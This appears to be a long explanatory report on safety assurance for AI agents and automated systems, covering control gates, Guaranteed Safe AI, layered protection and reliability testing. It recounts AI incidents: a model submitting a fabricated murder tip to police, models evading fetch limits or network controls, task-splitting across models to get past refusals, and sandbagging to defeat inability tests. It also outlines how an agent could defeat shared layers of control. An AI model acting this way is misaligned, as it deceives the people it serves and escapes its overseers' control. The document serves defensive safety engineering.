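The position and speed were accurate, the code was right, and the network could not bypass the switch. The proof is still valid, because it shows only that the drone stays inside if it can slow down by at least 5 metres per second squared. Whether it can depends on the motors, payload and wind. The engineers can test this in flight at full load, and can allow for what they don't know by braking earlier. If they set the takeover at 60 metres, the drone will stay inside even if it can slow down by only about 3.5 metres per second squared, but it will fly more slowly near the edges of the field.

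None of this requires evidence about the network. The Sufficiency premise often depends on facts about the conventional equipment and its surroundings, which engineers already know how to measure.

Even the right number does not protect a farm worker inside the fence, or a neighbour whose garden is downwind of the pesticide. A check for drift is fairly easy to add to the gate, which could shut off the spray when a wind gauge shows a strong wind towards the garden. Protecting the worker is harder without learned perception, unless the farmer locks the field and checks that it is empty before each flight.

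### Permitted actions by software agents

Rules for software agents have similar gaps. Suppose a company lets an agent delete any backup more than 30 days old, and also lets it pause the nightly backups while it repairs a database. Both permissions are sensible, but if a repair takes 31 days, every remaining backup is old enough to delete, and the agent can delete them all. An engineer who notices this can add a rule that the newest backup must always be kept, which a gate can easily enforce.

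Harm from a combination of actions is harder to prevent when no single gate handles all of them. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) split forbidden tasks between a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that refuses less, giving the strong model only the harmless-looking subtasks. When the task was to write code with a security hole, each model alone succeeded no more than 3% of the time, but the pair succeeded 43% of the time. A gate around the strong model would have received only ordinary programming questions.

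In other cases, a single action is harmful because of its content. For example, an agent might deliberately add a flaw to a program it has permission to edit. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a real case in which the agent apparently did not intend any harm.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, an automated process had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings. In the tip quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model claimed that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page.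 The website gave no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the tip.

The case is relevant to Sufficiency only if the model did not breach a technical boundary, and it seems not to have done so. The form was open to the public, and the police found no sign of a breach. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Even if a false murder tip counts as destructive, an instruction is not a technical boundary. Anthropic also puts the incident in a separate category from those in which Claude exploited a software flaw, bypassed a token or a fee, or used link shorteners to avoid the limits of its web-fetching tool.

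Those other incidents are failures of containment or access control. In Philadelphia, the model used a website in the ordinary way to send a statement it had made up. Anthropic says Claude was probably just producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. If so, a search for malicious intent would have found nothing either.

The practical harm was small. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the site flagged the tip as spam and that it never reached the centre that vets such information. But Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, more than two months after it was sent. Monitoring that looks only for break-ins would not normally flag a public form that was filled in correctly.

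A gate could have enforced a rule against submitting forms on live websites. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions another case where this rule would have helped, in which a model submitted forms on an unnamed government website when it should have stopped first. The rule is broad, because a search box is also a form, and an agent that cannot submit forms can't practise much of what people do on the web. A rule against submitting false tips would be far more precise, but a conventional program cannot determine whether the writer saw anyone on that street.

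Anthropic chose something close to the blunt rule. It shut down the process, added a validation step for future tests, and turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that new tools blocked every case in the report when Anthropic tested them. Because Anthropic already knew about those cases, this is only weak evidence that the tools would block a new one, such as a fake restaurant review or a false complaint about a doctor.

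### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious attempt to secure the Sufficiency premise is a programme called Guaranteed Safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). An ordinary gate has a rule about actions, and a separate hazard analysis has to explain why the rule prevents harm. Dalrymple and colleagues want the explanation itself to be a mathematical proof. It requires three parts:

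- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to checking, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a probability. Let W be the set of world models that fit what the engineers know, and let ε be the risk they are willing to accept. The verifier then has to prove that

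P(the specification is violated) ≤ ε for every model in W.

If the real world behaves like some model in W, the risk in the real world is at most ε.

For the drone, each model in W would combine a possible deceleration with a possible wind. An engineer unsure whether the deceleration was 4 or 5 would include both, and the verifier would reject a takeover distance of 42 metres because the drone crosses the fence in one of the models. The specification could also mention the farm worker if the world model described where workers go.

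The verifier is probably the easiest part to improve, because language models have become good at finding proofs that a program such as Lean can check. DeepMind's Tether gate is in effect a small example of the scheme. Its 11 kinds of action are the world model, and the proved properties of its policy are the specification. The gate's weak point is the world model, because the translation from shell commands into those actions is unproved.

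### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof is about symbols, and that applying it to the world depends on a model nobody can prove accurate. For many of the harms people worry about most, such as an engineered disease, an adequate model would need a lot of biology that nobody knows how to simulate and measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can make.

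Models of people are also harder to test than models of machines. Engineers can brake a drone a thousand times and compare the results with the formula, but the developer of an AI that advises a government on unemployment benefits can't repeat the same period with different advice. Employers and claimants will change their behaviour once they know how the AI decides, so data from before its arrival may be of little use for predicting what happens afterwards.

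A capable planner also makes errors in the model more dangerous. Suppose an AI searches through a million plans for the one with the best predicted result, and the world model wrongly classifies only one in 10,000 harmful plans as safe. If 100,000 of the plans are harmful, about ten pass the check. If the model's errors also give those ten high scores, the AI is likely to pick one of them, even though the model would look excellent in a test on randomly chosen plans.

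The specification may be harder still. Even if the world model predicted perfectly who would read a false murder tip and what they would do next, somebody would still have to define mathematically which outcomes count as harm. Wasting an hour of a detective's time is presumably a harm, but a sincere tip that turns out to be mistaken can waste just as much, and the police still want to receive it. People disagree about many such cases, and a proof cannot settle the disagreement.

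Proponents accept that the guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part of the approach by how much assurance they give, and they allow a developer to use a model that covers only the task at hand instead of one model of everything. The model can include wide margins for what is unknown, and a monitor can switch to a backup controller when events no longer fit the model, as a Simplex switch does. To guard against harm, a developer can use a cautious specification that also forbids many harmless outcomes.

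These replies work well for narrow tasks. A drone that leaves a wide margin is still useful, and so is an AI that designs a circuit to a written standard. The replies work much less well for a general assistant. If its model of people covers every way they might react to an email, some of those reactions will be bad, and the verifier will reject the email. The backup controller doesn't help once somebody has read the email.

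Developers who release a general assistant without a world model still rely on assumptions about how people will use it, but those assumptions are much vaguer and usually unwritten. Writing them down lets others challenge them, even if a full proof is out of reach. This is a good reason to use the method to organise hazard analysis, but a weaker reason to call the result "guaranteed".

### From the proposal to working systems

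*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses uncertainty in the world model. Its proposed system keeps many hypotheses about the world and updates their probabilities as data arrive. Before the agent acts, a guardrail searches the hypotheses that are still plausible for one that predicts a high risk of harm, and uses that risk in its decision. Suppose a drone's guardrail assigns a 90% probability to a deceleration of 5 and a 10% probability to a deceleration of 4. Averaged over both hypotheses, taking over 42 metres from the fence would carry a 10% risk of crossing it. A cautious guardrail would assume a deceleration of 4 and brake at 52 metres.

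The proofs bound the real risk only if the true hypothesis is among those the system considers. If ice on the propellers reduces the deceleration to 2 and no hypothesis allows for ice, the bounds do not apply. The experiments used a small simulated problem, which is very different from the task of an agent that writes to strangers.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed to build tools for writing world models and checking proofs against them. Its proposed applications included electricity grids, which are a sensible place to start because engineers understand their physics well and part of the specification is already law. The frequency in Britain must legally stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz in normal operation, and a verifier could plausibly show that an AI controller keeps it there. But when supply runs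 short, one way to hold the frequency is to disconnect customers, and a controller permitted to do that could satisfy the specification by cutting off a hospital, unless the specification also ruled that out.

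## Whether layers of protection fail independently

A developer who has doubts about a gate can put another barrier behind it. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face intrusion, when it added a second layer of network controls. The argument for combining imperfect layers usually involves a multiplication. Suppose a drone carries two fence programs from different firms, and either can cut the motors. Each fails on one in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the program has to act. The chance that both fail on the same demand would then be

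1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the same figures and call the reasoning simplistic. The multiplication is correct only if the programs fail independently, meaning that one program's failure does not make the other's more likely.

### Hard demands

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can tend to fail together even if their programmers never communicate, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of the drone's approaches are towards a stretch of boundary with an intricate outline, and each program fails on 1% of those approaches and on no others. Each still fails on 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, of all approaches. But both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, which is 100 times the one in 100 million expected if their failures were independent.

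Once the first program has failed, we know the approach was a hard one, so the second program's chance of failing is one in 100 instead of one in 10,000.

The general result is short. Let θ be the chance that a program written for this task fails on a particular demand. For two programs that separate teams wrote in the same way,

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The naive calculation leaves out the variance, which is zero only if every demand is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. They also calculated how the variance affects a system that takes a majority vote among several programs. In their example, a single program failed on two demands in 10,000, and the vote had to fail on fewer than one in a billion. Five programs would have been enough if they failed independently, but 17 were needed when difficulty varied as Eckhardt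 and Lee assumed. They had to assume how it varied because hardly anyone had measured it.

Layers of different kinds may fail together less often. If the second fence program used another method and had trouble only with long straight edges, the two programs would never fail on the same approach. This is a good reason to make layers different, but a developer who wants credit for it has to show that the layers tend to fail on different demands.

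### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Some engineers were already relying on independently written software. In N-version programming, which *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) traces to Chen and Avizienis, several teams write programs to the same requirements, all the programs run on every input, and a vote selects the output. The Airbus A310 had two different programs for its slats and flaps. Someone had also suggested buying software by mail order from hobbyists, on the theory that voting would make up for its faults.

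Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the theory statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

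Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed on about seven tests in 10,000. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these faults. The students also did not pick them up from classmates, since the coincident failures involved programs from both universities.

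Avizienis and several former students objected that the experiment was small, that the programs had been tested too little, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They had found very few identical faults in their own later experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because programs with different faults can fail on the same input. They also argued that their critics' 64-page specification had prescribed the algorithms in so much detail that it left little room for diversity.

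The best evidence in this dispute is probably a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. One of the critics took part, and the development method was close to the one the critics recommended. The results were also inconsistent with independent failures. Both experiments show that developing programs separately does not guarantee that they fail independently. Because the experiments used students and fairly small programs, they do not show how strongly failures coincide in large industrial systems.

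Diversity still helped a great deal. When Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes, the combinations failed on about four tests in 100,000, compared with 70 in 100,000 for an average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the combinations would have failed on roughly one test in a million. Adding two programs therefore reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 17, rather than several hundred. This is an average for one task, and it gives little idea of how much any particular set of three programs would gain.

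Language models now make it easy to produce extra versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* notes that programmers with the same training background or reference materials tend to make the same misinterpretations. We should expect this of language models too, since different models learn from much of the same public code. Checking that the programs look different is not enough, because measures of code diversity do not show whether programs fail independently, according to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026).

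Engineers can test directly for independence only at modest levels of reliability. To be 95% confident that the drone's two fence programs fail together no more than once in 100 million demands, they would need about 300 million realistic demands without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence for software that has to be this reliable. Anyone who could run that many tests could measure the pair's joint failure rate and would not need to assume independence.

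Ordinary debugging can also make layers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off, in which testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If both firms test their fence programs on the same field outlines, both will remove the faults those outlines reveal and leave the rest.

### A channel that may be perfect

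*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) identifies a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. Its example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, or channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many to plausibly claim that all of it is correct, so the requirement was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that engineers might reasonably claim its design has no faults.

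Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". A perfect channel never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. They set aside hardware breakdowns, which engineers understand better and can account for separately. Let a be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and b the probability that the simple channel is imperfect.

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
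2. A perfect channel never fails, so in that case the simple channel must be imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does.
4. The chance of system failure is then at most the chance that the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect, which is a × b.

Step 4 multiplies two probabilities, as the naive calculation does, but variation in the difficulty of demands no longer makes the result wrong. The simple channel either contains a fault or does not, however hard the demand is. If the complex channel fails, we learn that the demand was probably hard, but not that the simple channel has a fault.

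If a is one in 1,000 and b is one in 100, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. This bound applies to a real system only if each channel can bring about a safe state by itself and the channels share very little machinery. The engineers also need credible values for a and b. They can estimate a, down to about one in 10,000, by testing on realistic random demands. The weakest part of the method is the value of b, which is a judgement about how likely it is that proofs, reviews and failure-free tests have all missed something. Littlewood and Rushby find values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, but admit that nobody had experience of assigning them. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

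The estimates for the two channels can also be wrong for the same reason. If the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, both channels may have the fault. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a further probability C that some common cause defeats both channels, and the bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × a × b.

They suggest a value of one in 100,000 for C, in line with a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for such claims. With the earlier values of a and b, the total is about two in 100,000. If engineers improved both channels to one in 10,000, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000. Beyond a certain point, money is better spent on removing common causes than on improving either channel.

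In February 2005, a common cause disabled two layers of protection on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London. Two engines lost power because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers for moving fuel between tanks, and the one rated healthier was in charge, even though it could not send commands to the pumps. A separate computer monitored fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. The same faulty check of computer health therefore disabled both the fuel transfer and the warning. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

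### Small gates and second networks

Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar bound for a monitor that watches a continuously operating system, a case closer to the drone with its neural network. Suppose the network would steer the drone out of the field on one flight in 100, and the engineers are 99% confident that the fence unit is perfect. The drone then leaves the field on at most one flight in 10,000, plus whatever they allow for failures with a shared cause, such as a faulty position sensor.

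If the engineers replaced the fence unit with a second neural network, they could hardly claim that it might be perfect, because a large network almost certainly fails on some input. So b would be practically 1, and the bound would be no better than one flight in 100. The second network might still prevent most escapes, but to show this, the engineers would have to know how much the two networks tend to fail in the same situations. In a car, for example, two perception networks may both miss the same pedestrian. The bound was meant to avoid the need to estimate this overlap.

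This is a strong argument for small gates where somebody can write the rule down. It does not help when the rule is too hard for anyone to write, as with the hospital's drug formulas. The bound also does not cover a rule that permits something dangerous.

Each extra layer can also act when it should not. In May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 rolled faster than 40 degrees per second while its pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on board was designed to treat any roll rate that high as the result of a failed data connection. It triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main instruments during the recovery. Littlewood and Rushby therefore estimate false alarms separately, and require more confidence in a monitor whose interventions are dangerous.

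### Failures that an agent looks for

All these figures assume that demands arrive at random, but a capable agent can choose them. In the fence example, both programs fail on one approach in a million. If the network steers only towards the intricate stretch of boundary, both fail on one approach in 10,000. If it finds the exact spot where both fail, it can escape every time it goes there.

Littlewood and Rushby did not write about attackers, but their argument can be adapted. An agent may find a demand that defeats the complex channel, so it is safest to assume that a is 1. The bound is then b, or one in 100 with the earlier figures. This is much worse than one in 100,000, but it does not grow with the number of attempts, because it is the chance that the gate has any fault at all. Even a million attempts will fail against a perfect gate, but we should assume that a persistent agent will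 find a fault if there is one. Every copy of the gate will have the same fault, so adding copies does not help.

The value of C needs even more attention. The figure of one in 100,000 was for accidental common causes in a carefully engineered nuclear plant. An agent can search for a common cause, and software layers usually have several. Suppose a developer runs an agent in a container, filters its network traffic and has a monitor check its actions. The developer estimates that each layer stops 90% of the attacks that reach it, and so expects one attack in 1,000 to get past all three. If the layers all run on one Linux kernel, and 5% of attacks include a working way to take control of that kernel, then at least 5% succeed, which is 50 times the estimate, even if each layer stopped 90% of attacks when tested separately.

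A shared credential can have the same effect. If one administrator's password opens both the traffic filter and the monitor's logs, an agent that obtains it has defeated both layers. At OpenAI, the package service gave agents a way past network controls that had correctly blocked a direct connection. OpenAI's technical report includes the lesson that controls for preventing, detecting and mitigating attacks must be "robust and independent of one another".

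Learned layers may share weaknesses that do not appear in a diagram of the system. If one copy of a language model reviews the actions of another, text that misleads the first may well mislead the second. Using different models may not solve this problem. Bloomfield and Rushby cite research on altered images that disrupt image classifiers in general.

Aircraft engineers use common-cause analysis to examine what redundant parts share, including sensors, mechanisms and physical location. A developer of AI agents can similarly check whether layers of protection share credentials, kernels, update servers or administrators. For each shared item, the developer assumes that the agent controls it and asks which layers would still work. If none would, the agent could defeat every layer by controlling that one item, so the developer should not multiply the layers' failure rates to estimate the chance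 that they all fail.

### The layers of a nuclear plant

Nuclear plants show how to argue that a system with several layers of protection is safe without assuming that all the layers fail independently. A plant has an everyday control system, a shutdown system, and between them what Bloomfield and Rushby call the limitation system, which keeps emergency shutdowns rare. Engineers build the control and limitation systems carefully, but the safety guarantee comes from the shutdown system.

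Suppose ten disturbances a year would require a shutdown, but the limitation system corrects nine of them. The shutdown system then has to act once a year. If it fails on two demands in 100,000, we would expect a dangerous failure about once in 50,000 years. An assessor who doubts the limitation system can ignore it and assume ten demands a year, which gives a dangerous failure about once in 5,000 years. If that rate is acceptable, the safety claim does not depend on the limitation system.

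An assessor who does count the limitation system needs to consider that the disturbances that get past it may be the hard ones, like the approaches that defeated the first fence program. A failure rate that engineers measured on typical disturbances could then be too low for the ones that reach the shutdown system. The part of the argument that depends on a perfect channel avoids this problem, because a perfect channel handles hard demands as well as easy ones.

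Channels within the shutdown layer can also fail from a common cause. Protection systems often measure physically different quantities, such as temperature and pressure, so that one misleading measurement does not disable every channel. Stopping the reactor may also not be enough, because the fuel still needs cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake, but the tsunami that followed disabled nearly all the backup generators at once.

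A company could arrange the controls on a coding agent in the same way. Training and a second model that reviews the agent's commands would prevent most problems, and a small gate on a separate machine would cut the agent's network connection if the agent broke a simple rule. The company should not count on the first two layers to keep demands on the gate rare, because an agent trying to escape can test the gate as often as it likes. It should also make sure that the agent has no credentials for the gate's machine and cannot write to the server that supplies the gate's updates.

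## Claims that need behavioural evidence

A coding agent behind a perfect gate can still write a payroll program that underpays everyone. The gate cuts the network connection only when the agent breaks a rule, and arithmetic errors don't violate any of the rules. Whether the program is correct depends on the agent itself, as does the truth of three other claims that a company will usually want to make.

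| Claim about the agent | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Its permitted work is correct, and its reports about that work are true | Tests against known answers, and comparison of its reports with logs of what it did |
| It gets useful work done without constant intervention | The share of ordinary jobs it finishes with the gate switched on |
| It lacks the skill to break its boundary | Determined attempts to break that boundary, with good tools and plenty of time |
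| It rarely tries | Records of its behaviour in realistic work, including what it does after a refusal |

Usefulness is the easiest of these to measure, because interruptions are common and nobody has a reason to hide them. A low rate of wrongful refusals per action can still mislead, however. If a gate wrongly refuses only 1% of harmless actions and a typical job takes 100 actions, the chance of finishing a job without a wrongful refusal is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Tests should therefore count finished jobs as well as refused actions. Wrongful refusals also affect safety, because people weaken protection that keeps getting in their way, as Uber did when it delayed emergency braking.

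### A safety case for a stop sign detector

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is one of the most detailed methods for gathering evidence of correctness. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. The developer defines what the machine learning component has to do in its system, turns the system's safety requirements into requirements on the model, prepares the data, trains the model, verifies it, and deploys it. Each stage produces evidence for one part of a safety case.

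Their example is a neural network that finds stop signs in a car's camera images. The hazard is that the car misses a sign and enters a junction at speed. The engineers start from the number of missed signs they could accept per 1,000 miles, then account for the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance. They conclude that the network must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. It must also report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames and place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

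Developers of image detectors usually measure mean average precision, a score that combines missed objects, false alarms and position errors. The engineers require a score of at least 0.90 over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction. They must then show that a network with this score also meets the three original requirements.

The table shows part of the resulting case. The evidence follows the example, and the last column adds defeaters that an assessor might raise.

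| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements capture what safe driving needs | Expert review, or simulation of a car that just meets them | An average over frames may hide signs that the network never detects |
| The data suit British roads | Checks to remove foreign signs from images taken in Germany, and synthetic images to make up for a shortage of heavy rain | Synthetic rain may not look like real rain |
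| The network meets the requirements on new images | Tests on difficult images that the development team has never used | The tests may leave out conditions that nobody thought of |
| It still meets them in the car | The same tests, repeated on the car's own computer | The car's camera may get dirty or move out of position |

The last claim needs its own evidence because the car's computer runs a compressed version of the network, which stores its numbers less precisely.

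The defeater about averages is the most serious. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 80 metres in four seconds, so at ten frames per second the network gets 40 chances to detect the sign. It would almost never miss all 40 if the misses were independent, but a branch may hide the sign in every frame. A network that always detects 19 signs out of 20 and never the other has an average of 95%, and the car drives through one stop sign in 20. The engineers can avoid this by applying the 95% to each sign separately.

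Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for the most capable AI models rely on tests after development, whereas an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. AMLAS partly answers this objection by collecting evidence from every stage, but it does not determine how much evidence is enough. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise safety metrics among the open questions. Other teams have applied the method to emergency braking for pedestrians, a wildfire alarm and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. AMLAS is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples and does not yet cover large language models.

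### How much testing can show

The best result a test can give is no failures, and how much this shows depends on the number of trials. Suppose a component fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

A run of 3,000 trials without a failure supports a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 trials. If there is one failure, the same claim requires about 4,700 trials.

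For a payroll program that an accountant also checks, a failure rate of one in 1,000 may be good enough. A commercial aircraft needs a catastrophic failure rate no higher than about one per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Bloomfield and Rushby explain that after n failure-free hours, and with no other information, the chance of another n failure-free hours is only about 50%. Even this weak assurance would take a billion hours of testing, or around 115,000 years. The 95% bound would take three times as long. Even with 1,000 copies tested at once, the weaker assurance would take more than a century.

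The formula also assumes that testers draw the trials at random from the situations the component will meet in actual use, in the same proportions, and that they can recognise a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the usual benchmarks for AI systems do not meet this standard.

Independence is just as easy to get wrong. If a company runs an agent 100 times on each of 30 tasks, it has 3,000 trials. But if the agent always passes or always fails a given task, these trials count as only 30, and the bound on the failure rate is about one in ten instead of one in 1,000. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) said they believed such dependence hardly matters when failures are rare, but called for more research. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022)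 later warned that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, make reliability claims dangerously optimistic.

According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a cautious assessor may lose confidence in a program as its successes accumulate. A long run of successes may mean that the program is reliable, or that its successes tend to come in long runs, in which case the next failure may start a long run of failures. An assessor with little other evidence cannot rule out the second explanation by observing more successes.

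### Adding prior confidence

Aircraft manufacturers test their systems and also examine the design closely enough to have good reasons for thinking that it contains few or no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this prior confidence with the test results. The assessor needs to make only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this program has no faults", rather than assign a probability to every possible failure rate as in an ordinary Bayesian analysis. The method then uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that statement.

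Suppose the program is the drone's fence and it has run for n hours without a failure. The assessor has to consider what kind of faulty program would make the forecast worst. A very unreliable one would almost certainly have failed already, while a very reliable one would probably survive the next n hours as well. Let u be the chance that a faulty program survives n hours. The chance that the fence survives another n hours is then

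(0.9 + 0.1u²) / (0.9 + 0.1u).

This probability is lowest, at about 97%, when u is about 0.49, compared with about 50% without the prior confidence. For the next 10n hours, the same method gives a lower bound of about 93%, in line with Bloomfield and Rushby's rule that an assessor with prior confidence can look about ten times as far ahead. Most of that 93% comes from the prior. An assessor who is 90% confident that the program has no faults already gives it at least a 90% chance of surviving any period, and the testing adds only three percentage points.

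A manufacturer can use the tenfold gain repeatedly, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A new aircraft type might fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, and 10,000 hours of testing can support a claim about that period. The first year's record then supports a claim about the next. The earliest passengers face more risk than later ones, but the risk is still acceptable if the prior confidence was justified. Bootstrapping works only if the future resembles the past. A company that replaces its language model every few months may have to start again each time.

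In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) extend the method to more detailed beliefs and to programs that have failed some of their tests. They stress that an assumption that is cautious for one claim may not be for another, so the assessor has to repeat the calculation for each claim.

Prior confidence is hard to justify for a neural network. Few people would be even 1% confident that a large network has no faults. If the assessor of the fence had been only 1% confident that it had no faults, the guarantee for the next n hours would have been 18% instead of 97%. Zhao and colleagues therefore also allow weaker statements, such as 90% confidence that the network fails on no more than one input in 10,000, and suggest supporting them with evidence from development.

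A network's errors can come from the choice of architecture, from imperfect training, or from inputs with no settled answer, such as an image that different people label differently. Developers can at least try to eliminate the first two kinds, but no classifier can avoid the third. Mathematical verification can help with the reducible errors, but mostly in fairly small networks. It also usually proves that small changes to an image leave the network's answer unchanged, not that the original answer was correct.

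Bloomfield and Rushby add that developers can barely inspect what a network has learned. Choosing the training data carefully gives them some control, but a company that builds its product on someone else's language model lacks even that. A thorough AMLAS file justifies some confidence in a stop sign detector, but nobody has shown whether it justifies 90% or 20% confidence, and the conservative method cannot supply that figure.

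### Inability arguments

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, often make a different kind of argument, called an inability argument. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines this as an argument that a model could not carry out some dangerous action even if it were motivated to and nothing else prevented it. Such arguments are attractive because they don't require knowing the model's motives.

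The evidence can be direct or indirect. Suppose the claim is that a coding agent cannot break out of its sandbox. In a direct test, evaluators tell the agent to break out of an exact copy of the sandbox. An indirect test checks whether the agent lacks a skill it would need to escape, such as finding an unknown flaw in the sandbox's software. Indirect tests are often safer and take fewer resources, but they depend on the additional claim that the agent cannot escape without that skill.

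Both kinds assume that the model performs as well as it can in the test. A model that deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging) can appear to lack a skill it has. Testers can also fail to bring out a skill by giving the model poor tools or too little time. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes this problem in its checklist of defeaters, along with tests whose designers assumed from the start that AI systems lacked the ability in question.

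Google DeepMind published an inability case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025. The company argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation. It used tests to argue that Gemini did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents a review of the case by six outsiders.

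The reviewers doubted that severe harm requires so much stealth. They pointed to a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike in 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The harm came from one bad change sent through a privileged channel, with nothing hidden. This one counterexample is enough to undermine the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Their other example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss falls below the $1 billion that the reviewers use to define severe harm.

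The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about how Gemini performed on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities when deployed. DeepMind's safety case did not rule out that Gemini had underperformed on purpose. It also did not specify which tools and memory the model would have once deployed, or which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use it. The reviewers also noted that situational awareness makes a model more useful, so DeepMind will be trying to create an ability that the safety case relies on the model not having.

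The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, which allowed them to find the gaps. Other companies need such material too. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagine a robotics firm that wants to use a coding agent to write safety-critical software. The firm would benefit from a safety case for the model that it could include in its own safety case, but they report that developers do not currently provide these.

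### Behaviour changes with the setting

Even if a model can break its boundary, a developer can argue that it rarely tries. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during a hacking exercise. This tendency could drop more than 100-fold with the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. With those of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it could drop to less than 1% of its level under the simpler instructions OpenAI uses to evaluate research models, though OpenAI describes the Codex experiments as preliminary.

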